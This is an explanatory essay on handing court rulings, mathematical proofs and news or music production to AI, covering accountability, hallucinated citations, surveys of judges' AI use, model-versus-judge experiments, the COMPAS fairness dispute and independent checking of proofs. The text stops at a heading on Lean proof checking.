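# Delegating Court Decisions, Mathematical Proof and Cultural Production to AI: What Can Be Handed Over and Who Stays Accountable

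## What is being delegated in courts, mathematics and culture

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving an AI system a task whose result people will rely on. The task may be small, such as finding a precedent for a judge, or it may be the whole work, such as composing a song. In courts, mathematics and cultural production (news, music, books), people depend on results that they cannot easily test for themselves. A litigant cannot rerun her trial, most mathematicians who cite a theorem have never worked through its proof, and a newspaper reader was not at the council meeting. Each field therefore settled long ago who has to answer for a wrong result, on the assumption that a person had done the work or supervised the people who did.

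### Who answers for the work without AI

A judge hears the parties, decides, gives reasons and signs. The reasons tell the losing party why they lost and give an appeal court something to examine and possibly reverse. The judge who signs an opinion is responsible for it, even if someone else drafted it. In American courts, law clerks, usually recent graduates, often write the first draft. Much of this writing is routine, and courts most want to hand over the routine part. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States. The paper, whose first author is a Brazilian federal judge, describes colleagues who read files hundreds of pages long that differ in a few features, and who then write almost identical judgments.

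Mathematicians vouch for a proof by putting their names to it. A journal editor sends the paper to referees, other mathematicians who are usually anonymous and unpaid, to look for errors and judge whether the result deserves publication. Referees don't guarantee that the proof is correct, and the author still has to repair or withdraw it if someone finds a gap ten years later. A failed proof damages the author's reputation but doesn't lead to a lawsuit. That penalty is mild compared with what a court can impose, but the standard is stricter because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

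Publishers have editorial responsibility, the duty to answer for what they publish, whoever wrote it. A newspaper that prints a freelancer's libel can expect to defend it in court, and one that prints a mistake owes its readers a correction. Responsibility is less clearly assigned in music. A label or distributor delivers the track and a streaming service carries it, but listeners who feel cheated hold the named artist responsible.

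### Assisting, drafting and deciding

An AI system assists when a person does the task and uses the system's output as material. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference in March 2026 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A mathematician who asks a system whether a lemma is already in the literature uses it the same way, as does a reporter who has software transcribe an interview.

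Drafting delegates more, because the machine produces the text and a person decides whether to release it. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews in late 2025 with American judges who were early adopters of AI. Some had tried having AI draft opinions, but only after deciding the case themselves. The mathematical equivalent is a natural-language proof, written by a system in ordinary mathematical prose, that a mathematician reads, repairs and submits under her own name. In a newsroom, it might be a weather report that a model composes from forecast data and an editor approves.

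When a system decides, its result takes effect without any person having judged it. Ferrari and her co-authors mention regional projects in China that offer "robojudges". In mathematics, an example would be a theorem that mathematicians accept because software has checked the proof, though no person has followed the argument. In culture, the French streaming service Deezer runs a detector that tags tracks as wholly AI-made and automatically drops them from recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, puts the number at over 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. No editor can have listened to that many, so a machine is deciding what is recommended to listeners, whether a person or an AI composed it.

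The degree of delegation depends on what the person does with the software, which may be identical in all three cases. A judge delegates drafting when she checks a generated draft against the case file and rewrites it. If she signs the draft unread, she has delegated the decision too, whatever term the court's policy uses. Even assistance can affect the outcome. *Scaling Justice* (Markovich, 2026), an opinion piece on AI in justice systems, points out that a summary may leave out a nuance and that suggested wording may influence how a judge frames a question. A judge who reads the summary instead of a 400-page file has let the software select which facts she considers.

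### Language models and hallucination

Courts have used software for years to make predictions, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend. These systems find patterns in past cases and return a score or a category. The newer delegation mostly involves language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text on request.

Developers train such a model by giving it a stretch of text, having it assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. They repeat this over an enormous body of writing. Further training then favours replies that human raters preferred or that passed an automatic check. To answer a request, the model computes the probabilities for the next fragment, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.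 The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each computed from all the text before it.

This procedure yields fluent and often accurate text, but no step in it checks whether a sentence is true. A false statement or invented source that a language model presents as real is called a hallucination. An invented court case can be hard to spot because its citation has the same form as a real one, with two parties, a volume number, a court and a year. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey, includes a federal judge's account of a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI system write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo did not exist. The survey adds that research tools connected to a database of real cases can reduce such inventions. It is harder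 to stop a tool from misreporting what a real case held.

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* cites a count by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, of some 712 court decisions worldwide that dealt with material hallucinated by AI, about 90% of them from 2025. Most attention has gone to lawyers' filings, but PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that two American judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. The equivalent in a proof might be a lemma that nobody established or an inequality that fails in one corner case. An expert may need a week to check a false inequality, while looking up a fake precedent takes a minute.

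### Accountability, legitimacy and understanding

Arguments about delegation often involve three notions that people treat as interchangeable. *Accountability* for a result means that an identifiable person or body must explain it, can be challenged over it and faces consequences if it is wrong. A help desk that explains a decision but cannot change it and faces no consequences for it is not accountable. *Legitimacy* is a decision-maker's right to be obeyed or believed, which differs from people's willingness to obey or believe. *Understanding* means knowing why a result holds well enough to explain it to someone else and use it on a new case.

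Suppose a system orders a landlord to return £1,140 of a tenant's deposit without giving reasons, and a panel of experienced judges later agrees that the sum was right. The landlord cannot tell which part of his evidence failed, and an appeal court has no reasoning to review. The ruling is correct, but nobody can explain it, so on the definition above nobody is properly accountable for it. Having a language model write reasons afterwards would not be enough, because plausible reasons may not be the ones that produced the figure.

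Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, argues in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026) that something would still be missing even if the reasons were real and the public were content. On her account, the rule of law requires that judges could in principle be put on trial themselves, and it makes no sense to send an AI system to prison. This objection concerns legitimacy, so neither greater accuracy nor surveys of public opinion could answer it. Ferrari and colleagues cite an American study in which Black participants rated judicial legitimacy and procedural justice higher than White and Hispanic participants did when AI was involved in the decision. The study measured acceptance, but a court's right to decide a case can hardly depend on the ethnicity of the person asked.

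Judges also worry about acceptance. In a 2026 opinion of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Edith Jones added a footnote about an interview in which the trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, had described using AI as an adjunct to his work on an election-law case. In the footnote, which JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* reproduces, she conceded that this might not have been the case before her, but argued that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their judgment.

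In mathematics, a computer can prove a theorem with certainty without anyone understanding why it is true. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their computer-generated proof of the impossibility ran to about 200 terabytes. Software can verify the proof, and three named people are accountable for it, but no one can learn from it why the limit falls at 7,825.

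Readers can understand a popular text even if no one is accountable for it. For example, someone could use AI to generate advice on feeding infants and post it on an anonymous site, where a million parents read it. The advice may be clear and nearly all true, but if one line about quantities is wrong, there is no editor to correct it and no publisher to sue.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for the hardest version of this problem, harm for which no person seems fairly to blame. He started from the ordinary idea that we blame the maker or operator of a machine only if that person could know, and to some extent control, what it would do. Machines that learn weaken both conditions because their behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions someone wrote. If neither maker nor operator could have predicted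 the harmful act, it seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close.

Most of the scandals so far do not fit his description. A lawyer who files an invented precedent could have looked it up, so that is ordinary negligence. A judge fits the description better if she works from a machine's summary of a very long record, checks a good sample of the summary against the original, finds no errors, and misses the one omission that keeps a prisoner locked up for an extra year. She took reasonable care, and the developer tested the product and did not know about the flaw.

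One reply is that somebody chose to use the system, and the law can attach liability to that choice in advance, much as it makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. This settles who pays but does not show that anyone deserves blame, which was Matthias's concern. Accountability as defined above, however, does not require blame. A court administration can explain a failure, reopen the case and compensate the prisoner even if it did nothing morally wrong. The gap therefore seems less of a problem for institutions than for moral judgment of individuals, provided that some institution has accepted these duties beforehand.

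### How widely people use AI for this work

American federal judges who use AI mostly use it to assist them, not to make decisions. The best figures come from Jaitley and colleagues, who drew a random sample of 502 judges in 2025 and received 112 replies that December. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses, two (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, five (4.5%) to inform decisions and two (1.8%) to make them.

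These self-reports are not very reliable. When asked about tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, but fifteen of those judges had just named tools they used at least rarely. Several did not know what their clerks were doing. Strong feelings about AI may also have made judges more or less likely to reply, and the six responses from appeals judges are too few to support any conclusion about appeals courts.

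State courts look different, though the evidence is thinner. In spring 2025, 17% of 443 judges and court professionals said that their court was using generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). The following year's survey, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), had only 116 respondents. An overwhelming majority of them used AI in their own work, mostly through public tools such as ChatGPT and most often to draft and edit documents. Just over 10% said that their court had integrated AI into its operations. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show a decline. The gap between individual use and court-organised use in the 2026 survey is more telling, and Markovich calls this pattern "shadow AI". Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and courts,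 which is a reason for some caution about its optimism but does little to explain this gap.

Elsewhere, the courts themselves have been the first to turn to AI. Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazilian courts, which face one of the highest litigation rates in the world, are building their own generative AI systems under central rules, and that Chinese courts use software to find similar cases and draft judgments.

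*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) measures AI use in news without relying on self-reports. The study ran 186,507 articles, published online by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025, through a commercial detector called Pangram. The detector labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports scored high. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles, and many of the flagged opinion pieces carried the bylines of prominent guests.

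The finding depends on the detector, Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. An outside test found that its false alarm rate was 0.08%. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be human-written, so false alarms cannot explain the finding unless the test was badly unrepresentative. A rival detector agreed on 78.4% of a sample of flagged articles. The true share might well be a few points away from 9%, but it is not close to zero. A detector also cannot show what an editor did with the text before publication. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. Articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated were also 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims as those it labelled as human-written, which suggests that many newsrooms had not checked them closely.

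Music shows the steepest rise. Wholly AI-made tracks grew from 10% of daily uploads to Deezer at the start of 2025 to 44% in April 2026, according to company figures in ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms As Deezer Reports 44% Of Uploads*. By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. According to Wendel, AI-made tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Wendel also says that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent attempts to collect royalties by faking an audience, so much of this music seems to have been made for bots to stream.

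Some AI-made music reaches listeners who are unaware of it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries believed their playlists contained no wholly AI-made music. Of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one such track. These figures come from different groups, and a single track was enough to be counted, so the comparison shows less than Deezer's publicity implies. Deezer also licenses its detector to others. No other major streaming service has published comparable figures (Anadolu, *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms*), and the rest of the industry may differ.

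The evidence for mathematics is a set of particular results rather than a percentage. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics* dates the change to mid-May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest open problems. It also covers OpenAI's claim on 8 September to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

People disagree about how much further delegation should go. Some would give machines whatever they decide more accurately than people do. Others ask whether somebody can check the result independently, whatever produced it. A more cautious and very common position is that AI may help with almost anything as long as a person signs off, which works only if human reviewers can catch the machine's errors. Some lawyers and philosophers would keep certain decisions for people however well machines perform. Many mathematicians hold that human understanding is the aim of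 their subject, so a proof nobody follows leaves the main work undone. Some critics of AI in culture fear that it makes what people write and hear more alike, while others worry more that it could steer public opinion with no editor to answer for the effect. Others would prefer to redesign the courts, journals and platforms so that an institution is accountable for a delegated task before anything goes wrong.

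## Delegating what machines decide more accurately

The most direct argument for giving a decision to a machine is that the machine gets it right more often. On this view, a court should compare the error rates of a judge and a program, as a hospital would with two tests for the same disease. The best-known legal version of this argument is *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), which was published well before ChatGPT appeared. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, conceded that nobody might ever build a program that could write a persuasive legal argument, but he asked what would follow if somebody did.

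### Volokh's blind test

Volokh would evaluate a judge by its output and ignore its method. A program that reliably diagnoses diseases is good enough to diagnose, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and he thinks the same holds for a program that reliably writes sound judicial opinions. The program would have to write opinions because verdicts without them would not be credible. He proposes testing it with a contest in which the program and perhaps ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing who produced them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It needn't match the best judge in the country, because it would not be replacing that judge. A program proposed for a supreme court, though, would have to compete with experienced appeal judges.

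Legal questions rarely have a known correct answer to check against, so Volokh has the panel grade persuasiveness. A program that can write a winning brief for either side can write the best argument for every possible outcome of a case. If another component estimates which argument is most persuasive, the program can also pick a winner. Volokh reasons that if the experts find the resulting opinion convincing, they have thereby concluded that the result is correct. Courts could then promote the program as they promote people. It would first draft opinions for judges to review, and if judges kept adopting the drafts, courts could let it decide. Volokh uses a different test for findings of fact. His main practical worry is that litigants might hack the system or exploit its glitches.

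A study led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School, announced in June (Stanford University, 2026), came close to running this contest, though it tested teaching rather than judging. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The models won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026). The professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers (Salinas, 2026). Their preferences were also consistent with one another, which matters because Volokh's test requires a panel that agrees on what good work looks like.

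Ratings of AI-drafted judgments have depended on who graded them. Respondents in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) rated judgments drafted by chatbots above human ones for comprehensiveness and accuracy, even when the chatbot was Llama 2, a model from 2023. Polish examiners were much harsher in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which tested language models on the qualifying exam for the chamber that hears Poland's public procurement disputes. The examiners, experienced members of the chamber and judges, said of one model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models' factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%.

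Stronger models have appeared since, but the remark points to a lasting weakness in Volokh's criterion. A program built to persuade will succeed first with hurried readers. If a busy judge adopts its drafts week after week, that may show only that she is short of time, and the program would then get the promotion Volokh describes because she was not paying attention.

### Human error, inconsistency and delay

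The comparison with average humans matters because people decide poorly in ways that courts seldom measure. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), by Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, argues that government already runs on algorithms, in officials' heads and in the procedures of committees and courts. People forget, get tired and hold racial prejudices, and in groups they fall into groupthink or leave the work to one another. An agency that rejects a program as biased and opaque may therefore be keeping a process that is more so. Coglianese and Lai want officials to check, task by task, whether the conditions for machine learning are present and whether the program improves on the people now doing the work.

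When cases reach judges more or less at random, differences between the judges' decisions can show that some are wrong, even if nobody knows which ones. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reported that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Suppose that both judges drew from the same pool of applicants and that each application had a right answer. Their error rates must then add up to at least 83%, whatever share of applicants qualified, so at least one judge was wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

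Delay also does harm, since a correct ruling may be little use to a business that closed while waiting for it. Ferrari and colleagues cite a backlog of 40 million cases in India's lower courts. They also cite a report that some AI systems cut the time to process a case by more than half, though the report was published by IBM, which sells such systems. The claim concerns software that relieves judges of repetitive work, so it supports using AI for drafting at least as well as using it to decide cases. Delay is a reason to let a machine decide mainly when no judge would otherwise reach the case in time.

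### Language models and federal judges

To compare a language model directly with judges, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that American federal judges had already decided in a laboratory experiment (*Judge AI*, 2025). The case came from Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They had adapted a real war crimes appeal from an international tribunal and given 32 judges 55 minutes each to read the material and rule.

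The experimenters independently varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with an earlier precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, a difference with no legal bearing on the appeal. Law professors surveyed about the design predicted that precedent would matter more. Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. A party who used those reasons to plan an appeal would have missed what seems to have influenced the judges.

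By contrast, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in this experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, but failed.

They did not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. In passages quoted by Norton and Rapoport in a bankruptcy journal, they suggest that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They add that the model decided almost exactly as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must also think they judge better than the model. Posner made the same point by asking the audience "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

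The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds. Students may be unfit to be judges because they have never run a trial or assessed a witness, but that doesn't show they are wrong to follow precedent. Not all judges see departing from the law as part of their job, either. Cynthia Norton, a chief bankruptcy judge, says in the same article that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, she will hold her nose "and do it", though she might then urge the appeal court to reconsider. In the war crimes experiment, the judges responded to a fact that they left out of their reasons, so they were not openly softening a harsh rule.

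Posner and Saran's follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested the newer GPT-5 on an everyday legal problem. The human figures came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. When people from one state crash in another, a court must first choose which state's law applies. According to the French account *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the experiment varied the place of the accident, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. The rule, from Wyoming, selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The standard, from South Dakota, selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where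 both parties lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, close to chance. *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech magazine Computertrends, also lists the other models that Posner and Saran tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, and GPT-4.1, released about four months before GPT-5, scored 50%. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party this time, so the influence of sympathy in the war crimes case may not be general.

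"Correct" here meant agreement with Klerman and Spamann's reading of each doctrine. That reading is secure for the Wyoming rule, but a standard deliberately leaves room for judgment, so a judge who departs from the expected answer may be exercising that judgment. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the experimenters' own summary, posted by Lutzi (2023), adds that judges who should have applied the South Dakota standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident instead. Most American courts once followed that rule, so some of the apparent randomness was old habit. Yet judges were also less predictable than the experimenters expected under the seemingly clear Wyoming rule, where discretion is a weak explanation.

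These results undercut an early reply to Volokh, *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, which called AI particularly ill-suited to applying rules. But they cover a single legal question with the facts neatly laid out. In a real court, a clerk would probably have researched the question before the judge ruled. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment in 2022, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. The study supports letting a model check which state's law applies, but it provides much less evidence about a trial in which the parties dispute who was driving.

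### Cases without an agreed answer

The accuracy of a sentencing decision is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers used the judges' average as a stand-in for the correct sentence, and every model came closer to it than a typical judge did.

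That bar is low. Suppose that judges give an average of eight years for an offence and typically stray from that by three. A program that gives nine years every time is closer to the average than the typical judge, and a printed chart of usual sentences would be too. If the judges as a group punish too harshly, a program near their average repeats the harshness and still scores well. The smaller variation is a real gain in consistency, which matters because people who did the same thing should not get very different sentences, but the study had no independent way to measure accuracy.

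Consistency can also hide disagreement that ought to be visible. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared how models and people answered questions that depend on what is reasonable. Their typical answers were often similar, but the models' answers varied much less than people's. If 40% of a community thinks a precaution was unreasonable, a jury has some chance of reflecting that. One model deciding every such case would give the majority's answer each time, and any mistake in that answer would recur in every court that used the model.

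Models are also not always consistent. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked models to interpret legal text and found that changing the format of a question could change the answer. A litigant would call that arbitrary if a judge did it. GPT-5's perfect score shows that newer models can be consistent when the doctrine is clear, but ambiguous wording is a harder test.

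Some researchers now try to score judgment itself. *JusticeAxis* (2026) sorts a model's answers by whether they are closest to a reference judgment, to rigid rule-following or to discretion without legal grounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash was closest to the reference in 90.6% of cases, to rigid rule-following in 5.5% and to ungrounded discretion in 3.9%. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, was closest to the reference in only 54.7% of cases and made ungrounded choices in 30.5%. When the researchers gave it a legal search tool, its ungrounded choices fell to 1.6%, while its rigid ones rose from 14.8% to 18.0%. The formalism that Posner and Saran observed may therefore depend partly on how a model is set up, and later models may well strike a better balance. But someone had to write the reference judgments, and a lawyer who thinks they depart too far from the rules would score the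 same answers differently.

In a hard case, competent judges who agree on the facts and have read the same precedents still disagree about the answer. Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham, calls this difficulty normative uncertainty. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast about her work (Frazier and Cox, 2026), she argues that judges are often unsure what they ought to do, and that the debate over a right to a human decision has neglected this. Her argument weakens the claim that humans have an answer which machines lack, but it also leaves nothing for a test of accuracy to measure. A developer could train a model to predict what a respected judge would decide, but Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a perfect prediction, drawn from patterns in legal texts, would not rest on the sort of reasons that a valid decision requires. Volokh would reply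 that the written opinion supplies reasons which anyone can assess. More data on performance won't settle this dispute, because it is about whether reasons must have produced a decision or need only support it.

### Which errors matter more

Even where every case has a right answer, a single accuracy figure gives all mistakes the same weight. Two systems could each return 50 wrong verdicts in 1,000 criminal trials, making both 95% accurate. If one convicted 45 innocent people and freed 5 guilty ones, while the other convicted 5 innocent people and freed 45 guilty ones, almost any criminal lawyer would prefer the second. How many guilty people a court should free to spare one innocent person is a moral question, and somebody has to answer it before anyone can say which system performs better.

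Researchers studied such errors at scale in bail decisions years before language models reached the courts. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues took about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a program to predict that risk from the defendant's record, current charge and age.

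The simulation suggested that if the city let the program choose whom to jail, it could jail as many people as before and reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7%, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The judges made their worst mistakes with the riskiest defendants. They released almost half of the defendants the program ranked in the top 1% for risk, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

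Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the program learned from people whom judges had released. If judges jailed others because of something they noticed in the courtroom, such as a threat to a witness, then released defendants who look the same on paper are a poor guide to how those others would have behaved. The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the program jail more of them, riskiest first, until its jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. The program's choices prevented more failures than the stricter judges' choices did.

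That comparison does not require knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For the headline percentages, the researchers had to estimate this, because the program in the full simulation also releases people whom judges had jailed. The simulation assumes that courts follow the program, whereas judges often depart from risk scores. It is still strong evidence that judges misjudged flight risk, but a judge may also have been considering violence or a defendant's children. The researchers found that violent crime fell too, but the data did not cover judges' other aims.

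### The dispute over COMPAS

A fierce argument about these errors concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom police did not arrest again within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica called the score biased. Northpointe, the company that sold it, answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended.

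Both sides had their numbers right, and an invented example shows how that is possible. Two groups have 1,000 people each, with 500 future reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. A score flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and in each group 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
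| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, which was Northpointe's defence. But someone who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, which was ProPublica's complaint. This gap arises even though the example treats both groups the same way. The first group has more reoffenders, so it receives more flags and more false alarms, and those false alarms fall on fewer non-reoffenders.

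Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, derived the general relation in 2017. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *tpN*. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

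false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different values of *p*, their false alarm rates must differ unless the score flags no reoffenders or makes no false alarms. A developer can equalise the false alarm rates only by letting *v* or *t* differ between the groups. Suppose she lowers the threshold in the second group until its false alarm rate is also 30%. The score then wrongly flags 240 people there. Even if it now flags all 200 reoffenders, only 200 of the 440 people flagged (45%) will reoffend, so a flagged person in that group is much less likely to reoffend than one in the first.

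As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ, greater accuracy cannot remove the conflict unless the predictions are perfect. Which measure matters more depends on what the court does with the score. If a flag sends a person to jail, a high false alarm rate in one group means that more of its harmless members lose their freedom, and ProPublica's measure seems more urgent. If a flag only leads to the offer of a place on a treatment programme, it matters more that it indicates the same level of need in each group. The reoffending rates are also open to challenge, because COMPAS data record new arrests. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often than they do.

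Defenders of scores can reasonably argue against going back to judges alone, because a judge who jails people on a hunch about their future also flags some of them wrongly, and the same equation applies to her. But nobody can calculate her error rates, because she does not record a prediction for each defendant. A program's developers can rerun it with another threshold and count who would go to jail. In a similar exercise, Kleinberg and colleagues found that their program could reduce failures to appear while narrowing racial gaps in jailing.

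The reply shows that removing the score would hide the trade-off without ending it, but it does not settle who may choose the threshold. Northpointe kept its formula secret, and ProPublica had to request the scores from the county and do the counting itself. A legislature or court that set the threshold in public would have to explain its choice, whereas a vendor's default setting can apply to thousands of cases even if no official has defended it.

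### AI arbitrators and public acceptance

Commercial arbitration avoids several of these difficulties. The parties agree by contract to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, usually only money is at stake, and a narrow class of cases gives developers many similar examples. Volokh had already suggested trying AI judges in arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it takes effect, so in practice the association has delegated the drafting and left the decision to a person.

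Bridget McCormack, who heads the association, was previously chief justice of Michigan's supreme court. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* recounts that she reviewed complaints there that lower judges had overlooked key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. Software that must address every claim in a file could plausibly reduce such omissions. The association could test this by having two human arbitrators decide a sample of the same files without seeing the draft. Errors would matter more here than the small scale suggests, because American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds. A small subcontractor that signs a large builder's standard form may also have given little real consent.

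Sir Geoffrey Vos, until recently the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects such decisions to spread. According to Legal Cheek, he thinks the public will probably accept decisions made by AI in time. He may be right, particularly if people first encounter AI in small claims that would otherwise wait for years. But people may accept AI decisions just because they are fast and cheap, even if they are inaccurate. Vos's successor, Sir Colin Birss, once used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment and called it "jolly useful". Under the position statement he issued in October 2026 as the judiciary's lead judge for AI, though, AI tools may support judges but must not determine the outcome of a case.

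## Delegating what can be checked independently

A program that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong in the case that matters. If somebody can check each answer before anyone relies on it, the program's record matters much less. On this view, people may hand a task to a machine when checking the result is easier than producing it and the check does not depend on the machine that produced it. Mathematics is the best test of this idea. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs that no person has read in full, and mathematicians had to decide how far to trust a computer's check of them.

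### Finding an answer and checking it

Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may have to try dozens of candidates. Anyone who receives the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the answer came from a mathematician or from a program that first proposed a thousand wrong pairs, because multiplying a wrong pair gives a different number.

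The check must also be independent. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. An independent checker that overlooks 5% of errors misses 5 of them. If the checker is a copy of the same system, it may share the misunderstanding behind an error and overlook, say, 80% of them, so it misses 80. A reader told only that the answers were checked cannot tell which kind of checker was used.

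A long proof can be almost as hard for people to check as to find. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and declared themselves 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales wanted more certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014.

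### How Lean checks a proof

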